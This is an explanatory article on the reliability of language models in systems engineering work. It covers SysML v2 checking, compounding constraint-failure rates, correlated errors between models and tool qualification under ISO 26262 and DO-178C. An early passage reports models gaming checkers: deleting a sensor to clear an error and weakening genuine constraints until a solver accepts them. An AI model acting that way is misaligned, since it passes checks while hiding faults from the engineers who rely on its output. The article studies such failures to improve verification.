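A system model can follow every rule of SysML v2 and still break its brief. Here is a short example for the cooling pump:

```
package CoolingPump {
    private import ScalarValues::*;

    part def Pump {
        attribute massKg : Real = 13.0;
        attribute flowLitresPerMinute : Real = 42.0;
        attribute costUSD : Real = 850.0;
    }

    requirement def MassLimit {
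        subject pump : Pump;
        require constraint { pump.massKg <= 12.0 }
    }
}
```

A conformance checker would accept the file because every name refers to something that exists and every value has a suitable type. It checks whether the 12 kg limit is written properly, but not whether the 13 kg pump described in the file meets it.

A second program could compare the two numbers, as in the solver-guided repair of schedules and medical software. But it would approve the pump if the language model had mistakenly written the limit as 14 kg.

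The correction process could also introduce a deviation. If a connection to a temperature sensor causes an error, a language model can remove the error by deleting the sensor. Sarkar similarly observed a model weakening genuine constraints until a solver accepted them. LaVoie and colleagues didn't measure whether corrections removed anything important, and they say that passing the checker doesn't show that a system model represents the intended system.

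*Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* (Marini and Krus, 2026) evaluates syntax and design separately. Five language models design a drone for rescuing flood victims, using PlantUML, another text language for diagrams. A reviewer first corrects the syntax and saves a copy, then corrects the design against requirements such as including a hoist and a parachute. Comparing the saved copy with the final version shows which corrections were about engineering.

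### What students and chip designers object to

People who use models for engineering tasks often complain that the output doesn't suit the job. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed 962 exchanges with AI tools that 145 first-year software engineering students had recorded in journals. The students reported 172 interventions, such as editing an answer or changing the prompt. The output was unsuited to the task in 128 of these and incorrect in 29, with some involving both problems. Unsuitable output included answers that were too general or went beyond the project's scope. The researchers could not identify a problem in 26 of the interventions.

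The 128 cases include both deviations from the input and answers that lacked details the model hadn't received. A suggestion that conflicts with a stated platform limit is a deviation. But one student who was designing a medical device workflow got an answer with too little detail about the project, and only then gave the model more information. The researchers counted inconsistent requirements as incorrect output, so most self-contradictions that students noticed should be among the 29.

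Students could report only the problems they noticed. They rated 82% of the answers as perfect, and the journal required them to describe an intervention only when they reported a flaw. Beginners may recognise an overly general answer more easily than a subtle mistake, which would make incorrect output look rarer than it was.

Experienced engineers had similar complaints. In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 hardware and software engineers who worked on integrated circuits at a large chip company. The most common problem, mentioned by 11 engineers, was that the company's AI tools misread documents. A tool might take a value from the neighbouring cell of a table, or rely on a footnote instead of the main text. These are clear deviations from the supplied material. A tool that misread a pump's data sheet in this way could give the maximum flow instead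 of the rated flow.

Nine engineers said answers were too generic, and six reported trouble with numerical tasks, such as converting between number formats. Only three mentioned inconsistent answers. These figures show how many people raised each problem, not how often it happened.

None of the engineers saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the tools. They relied on their teams' existing code review and tests. In chip design, such checking takes more than half of the development effort. They also asked the tools for small pieces of work that they could check separately. One engineer got good results with 10 to 20 lines of code but found that the tool could go wrong when asked for a single change to 100 lines.

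This confidence may not carry over to teams with weaker checks. The researchers also interviewed only heavy users, which excluded people who had given up on the tools. Eight of the 17 engineers doubted that a novice could reliably spot inaccurate output, which is another reason to be cautious about the students' ratings.

### Which engineering work lacks measurements?

The two studies that compared language models' output with experts' work on requirements for physical systems used one fictional vehicle and two small sets of requirements, 33 in total. The SysML v2 test was larger, but its system models mostly described parts and connections, and very few contained formal requirements. Its descriptions were also tidier than many real specifications, which can be incomplete or contradictory.

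None of these studies gives an error rate for structural calculations, mechanical drawings, chemical processes or electrical power systems. The study of chip designers reports problems they described in interviews, so it doesn't show how often a model makes a mistake in a circuit design.

Shefa and colleagues also left two of INCOSE's criteria, feasibility and verifiability, out of their requirements test because the supplied material contained too little information about what the organisation could build and test. The cooling pump is feasible only if some design can meet the limits on flow, mass and cost together. A model could find every ambiguous sentence in the brief and still fail to detect that no design can meet all three limits.

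## What do the failure rates imply for an engineering workflow?

A model that meets 98% of its constraints will still miss at least one in most long briefs. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten misses, about one design in ten still has an undetected error. Safety standards for cars and aircraft handle unreliable tools mainly by having engineers assess whether someone or something else would catch a tool's mistakes. Engineers can use the same test to decide where a model's work is worth the time to check.

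### From one constraint to a whole brief

Suppose a brief has N constraints and a model misses each one with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that a draft meets them all is

P(all met) = (1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−εN).

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for a chain of reasoning steps that must all be correct. A draft misses εN constraints on average. With 50 constraints and a 98% chance of meeting each one, that is one miss per draft, and 36% of drafts meet all 50 (0.98⁵⁰).

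A reviewer who catches 90% of the violations, and corrects them without breaking anything else, lowers the violation rate from 0.02 to 0.002. The share of drafts with no violations left is then 0.998⁵⁰, or 90%.

To have a 99% chance of meeting all 50 constraints without review, the model would have to meet each one with probability 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.9998. That is roughly one miss in 5,000 constraints, 100 times fewer than at 98%.

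| Model meets each of 50 constraints | Review catches | Drafts with no violation left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | no review | 36% |
| 98% | 40% | 55% |
| 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 99.8% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.98% | no review | 99% |

GPT-5.4 typically caught 40% of the badly written requirements when Shefa and colleagues had it review NASA's requirements. That is a different task from finding violated requirements, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model reviewer will catch 90% of violations.

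### How well does the formula fit real results?

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant. We can check this with DELEGATE-52, the test of repeated edits and reversals by Laban and colleagues, which reports scores after one round trip and after ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of a document's score in the first round trip. At that rate it would score 72 after ten (0.968¹⁰), but it scored 80.9.

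This is only a rough test of the formula, because the score measures similarity, not probability. The share of runs with at least one critical failure is a probability, so it tests the formula more directly. A critical failure is a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip.

| Model (2026 test) | Score after one round trip | After ten: predicted | After ten: measured | Runs with a critical failure after one | After ten: predicted | After ten: measured |
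| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 14.9% | 80% | 71.5% |

The formula was too pessimistic for all four models. One likely reason is that some documents are much harder to edit than others. If half of the documents never lost anything and the other half lost 6.4% in each round trip, the average would be 96.8 after one round trip and 76 after ten. That is higher than the formula predicts, because half of the documents would stay at 100. Repeating the same edits may also have slowed the losses, since a model can't lose the same paragraph twice.

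For GPT-5, the formula at first predicts too few critical failures. After three round trips, it predicts them in 38% of runs, but the measured figure was 42.1%. An engineer who fitted the formula to the first edit would have underestimated the damage over the next two.

The formula can also overestimate how often models follow every instruction on a list. In *When Instructions Multiply*, 57.4% of answers to prompts with five instructions followed all five, which corresponds to about 89.5% for each instruction. At that rate, at least 33% of answers should follow every instruction on any list of up to ten, the longest tested. On a list longer than five, the measured share was 21.3%. Models followed individual instructions less often as the list grew, so a rate measured on short briefs is too high for long ones.

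Fitting a curve to real results may be better. Harada and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on results for up to nine instructions, and its predictions for ten were off by an average of 3 percentage points. About 500 samples were enough for text and 300 for code. But the samples need a reliable checker. GPT-4o passed 81.5% of the answers to prompts with five instructions, while a program passed only 57.4%.

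### When errors depend on one another

Even if each constraint is met in exactly 98% of drafts, the share of perfect drafts can range from 0% to 98%. It is 0% if every draft misses exactly one of its 50 constraints, and 98% if all the misses fall in the same 2% of drafts. The 36% figure holds only when the misses are independent.

Missed requirements cluster in the same drafts when they share a cause. A model that misreads the units in a pump brief may get the mass, flow and pressure wrong together, while its other drafts are fine. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on *Humanity's First Exam* fell in a few question families. When requirements compete, the misses are spread across more drafts. If a lighter pump moves less water, a draft that meets the mass limit may miss the flow requirement, so few drafts meet both.

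Dependence between the writer and the reviewer is more dangerous, because the 90% figure assumes the reviewer is equally likely to catch every kind of miss, and a second model may not be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

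In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how much independence different models provide. They repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Ron and colleagues used coding agents instead of human programmers, in 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed 200 initial tests.

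Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Having three versions vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single version to 131, and about 68% of the groups of three had no failures. If the versions had failed independently, the average for these groups would have been below one. A second or third model is therefore worth having, though it may help far less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Clarifying an ambiguous brief may prevent errors that every version would otherwise share.

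### How many clean trials does a claim need?

Suppose a supplier says that a model breaks a constraint less than 0.1% of the time. If the true rate is p, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To support the claim at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when p is 0.1%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
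| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.02% | about 15,000 |

The last row shows the failure rate needed for a 99% chance of meeting all 50 constraints without review. If one trial fails, the engineer would need more trials, about 4,700 in total, to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

A short trial can prove little about a failure rate. In the missile experiment, passing all 200 tests is evidence only that a program's failure rate is below about 1.5%. The versions that passed later failed on about 0.04% of inputs on average, and a program with that rate has a 93% chance of passing 200 tests.

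Trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work. Sixty drafts with 50 constraints each provide 3,000 checks, but if misses cluster by draft, those checks may provide little more evidence than 60 independent trials. Sixty trials without a miss support a failure rate below about 5%. Running one pump brief 3,000 times would reveal a lot about how the model handles that brief, but very little about how it handles others.

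After a model update, the engineer has to start the 3,000 trials again, because the old results came from a different system. The engineer can still reuse the old test cases. Newer models are usually better, but not at everything. GPT-5.5, for example, found fewer of the problems in NASA's requirements than GPT-5 did. A new prompt or harness can also change the failure rate.

Conventional tools face the same difficulty. *ESBMC* (2026) discusses how ESBMC, a program that searches software for errors, could be approved for aviation projects, and notes that each release that changes its capabilities may need to be qualified again. Running 3,000 trials of a language model at 20 drafts a day takes 150 working days, and the developer of a commercial model may well replace it before then. Automatic tests can run much faster, but only for constraints that a program can check.

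### A risk framework without rates

Few teams will have measured failure rates for their own tasks, so they need another way to decide how much checking to do. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying each use of a model by its autonomy and impact. The four autonomy levels are based on those used for self-driving cars.

| Autonomy level | What the model does | Example for the pump |
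| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, assisted | Improves material the engineer supplied | Rewords a requirement |
| 1, guided | Suggests options, and the engineer approves each one | Proposes three motors |
| 2, supervised | Carries out a task while a person monitors it | Drafts the full set of requirements |
| 3, fully automated | Acts without human oversight | Changes the controller's settings |

Impact has three levels. At low impact, an error has minor or reversible consequences. At medium impact, an error can spread into later work and affect cost, quality or safety. At high impact, the model directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or handles sensitive data.

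Autonomy and impact together determine which of four risk classes a use falls into. For minimal risk, normal quality management and a plausibility check by a person are enough. Low risk requires continuous monitoring. Medium risk requires explicit validation before deployment and a person to confirm the output. For high risk, Otten and colleagues recommend extensive validation, a fallback if the model fails, and an assurance process like those for safety-critical systems.

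One of their examples is a requirements checker that flags problems and suggests new wording. The engineer approves every change, so its autonomy level is 1, and a bad change could affect later decisions, so its impact is medium. They rate its risk as low because they expect the engineer to detect deviations immediately. Their other example is a system that tells people with little legal knowledge whether a law applies to them. Nobody checks its answers, and a wrong one could be costly, so they rate its risk as high.

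The framework contains no measured failure rates, and Otten and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet quantify how mature an application is. A checker that finds 95% of faulty requirements therefore gets the same class as one that finds 30%. The number of uses doesn't change the class either, even though a 0.1% failure rate produces ten errors in 10,000 uses.

The requirements checker's low rating also seems too generous. An engineer can reject a bad suggestion but can't see a problem the checker didn't flag, and the best model in the NASA test missed more than half of the problems. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) adds a third dimension that may help here, "artifact observability", which presumably means how easily people can inspect what the model produced.

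### When does a software tool need qualification?

Safety engineers have long worked with tools that can make mistakes, and they use tool qualification to show that a tool is dependable enough for a particular use. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases the decision on two ratings, which Iskande explains in *ISO 26262 Essentials*.

Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither put an error into a safety-related part nor cause someone to miss one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the project would prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

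| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team can qualify the tool using evidence from earlier use, an assessment of how the supplier developed it, tests of the tool, or proof that the supplier followed a safety standard. The suitable method also depends on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle part would be.

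The rating applies to a particular use of a tool. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* (Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch) gives the example of a program that packs software files into an archive for release. It could corrupt a file, so its impact is TI2. But if the team unpacks the archive and compares every file with the original, they are very likely to catch the corruption. Because of such checks, a program that often fails can need no qualification, even though a more reliable program with unchecked output does.

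In aviation, DO-178C covers airborne software and DO-330 covers the qualification of tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification when a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process without verifying its output. A compiler usually doesn't need qualification, because the team tests the program it produces. According to Pothon's *Dissimilar tools*, the team can verify a tool's output with a combination of reviews, analyses and other tools.

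The amount of work depends on whether the tool could introduce an error or only miss one. A tool that generates source code for the most critical software has to meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews that code. A typical verification tool, which could only miss an error, has to meet 14, and the team doesn't need evidence of how the supplier developed it.

Regulators are extending this approach to AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference that AI tools may not need qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify their output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool's qualification should match the risk.

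Whether a language model could pass qualification is less clear. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop, points out that qualification expects predictable behaviour and concludes that a person has to stay involved until the standard changes. (ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.) ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324, planned for the end of 2026.

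### Drafting requirements and changing control code

Neither standard applies to a pump for an industrial laser, but suppose the pump cools the battery of an electric car. A model drafting the pump's requirements could write 40 litres an hour instead of 40 litres a minute. This error could put a fault into the car, so the impact is TI2.

The detection rating depends on how engineers review the draft. If they compare each requirement with the need behind it and check that every need has a requirement, they may have a case for TD1. If they only read the draft for clarity, they would miss the wrong flow rate, and TD3 is more realistic. Later tests might not reveal the mistake, because a pump that moves 40 litres an hour passes a test written from the faulty requirement.

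*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified internal workings if qualified people verify the output, and that using a model as a drafting assistant fits this practice. The argument is sound, but it depends on how many errors those people catch. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A model that changes control code also has an impact of TI2, because it could delete the command that shuts the battery down when the coolant overheats. More automatic checks are available here: a program can compare the old and new files to find changes outside the permitted section, a compiler and a static analyser can reject some faulty code, and tests can confirm that the shutdown still works. Together these checks might support TD1, provided that someone other than the model derived the tests from the requirements.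 If the model writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

Checking that a script runs without error is not enough to show that it is correct. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examined scripts that leading models wrote for safety tasks on building sites. About 85% ran without error, but 45.3% of those silently violated the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Only 16% of all scripts had even basic error handling.

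For the most critical aircraft software, a team that skipped code review because it trusted the model would have to meet all 76 objectives. It would also need evidence about how the supplier developed the model, which a customer of a commercial service is unlikely to have. Reviewing and testing the code as if a person had written it is more practical.

A model that only reviews requirements can't introduce errors into them, but an engineer who checks a draft less carefully because the model approved it is relying on the model to catch errors. The team then needs evidence of how reliably it does so, and a catch rate of 30% to 47% would be hard to defend.

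### Building the checks into the work

The brief is the best place to start. If the requirements emerged over a long conversation, restating them in a new session can help. But models can recite a constraint and still break it, so restating the requirements can't replace checking the design.

A ledger of accepted constraints gives later checks a fixed reference for the design. A solver can check the ledger for conflicts, and a person should compare each entry with the original request. The ledger should also include assumptions the model introduces, such as the 24 V supply, marked as awaiting approval.

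Programs should check as many constraints as possible. Suppose a program can reliably check 40 of the 50 constraints, and the model corrects every violation the program finds. A person reviews the other ten and catches 90% of the violations. With the same model, which follows each constraint 98% of the time, the share of drafts with no remaining violation is 0.998¹⁰, or 98%, compared with 90% when the person reviews all 50. The person also has a fifth as many constraints to check.

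It's worth running the programs after every edit to catch errors before they spread. If an edit mistakenly changes the motor's mass from 4.1 kg to 1.4 kg, for example, the model may choose a heavier housing in the next edit to use the spare mass. Simple arithmetic leaves out this benefit. If each of ten edits has a 5% chance of introducing an error and a check catches 90% of errors, about 95% of documents end up clean whether the check runs after each edit or once at the end.

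Applying style and format rules in separate passes may help models follow them. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most advanced models followed every instruction in fewer than half of coding tasks with three or more instructions. They did better, by about 8% on one benchmark, when they revised the code over several turns instead of following every instruction at once. The code was no more likely to work, however, so the engineer should rerun the functional tests after the style changes.

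Human review is most valuable for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether the brief reflects what the customer needs, whether a figure has any basis, and whether something important is missing. The reviewer should see the design and the evidence from the checks, not only the model's summary of its work.

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) goes further for car software, proposing that AI tools write the architecture, code and tests and take part in reviews, while conventional tools such as static analysers check their output. This would leave few tasks for people. Slotosch describes the idea as primarily theoretical. It would work best for errors that conventional tools can find, but they can't detect when a well-written requirement specifies the wrong thing.

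### Engineers make mistakes too

The same arithmetic applies to people, so it would be unfair to compare a model with a perfect engineer. An engineer who meets each of 50 constraints 99% of the time produces a fully compliant design only 61% of the time. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that tools can do better than people at tedious, repetitive tasks that need attention to detail, and AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* describes automated tools as potentially more reliable than humans at some tasks.

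Models have done better than people in some comparisons outside engineering. The best models beat human raters on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and a model found more of the errors planted in long stories than two hurried novelists did. Studies such as those by Topcu and Shefa use experts' work as the standard, so they can't measure how often the experts are wrong.

The 1986 missile experiment is closer to engineering. The human programmers' versions also failed together more often than chance would predict. As with the agents, a few types of fault accounted for most of the shared failures, especially in the geometric calculations. People are therefore not fully independent reviewers of one another either. The comparison is about how failures cluster, so it doesn't show whether people or agents fail more often.

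Review also takes time, some of it spent on false alarms. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a $50 review catches 90% of errors. If an uncaught error costs $200 to fix later, the review saves $18 on average, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth doing. If the error means scrapping $20,000 of pump housings, the review saves $1,800 on average. EASA similarly recommends matching the effort to the safety risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. Thomas and Wagner warn against both relying on models too much and rejecting them without good reason.

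The fairest test would be to give engineers and models the same briefs, apply the same checks to their work, and compare the remaining errors and the total cost, including review. A team could run this test on its own past projects, where it already knows which mistakes reached the workshop.
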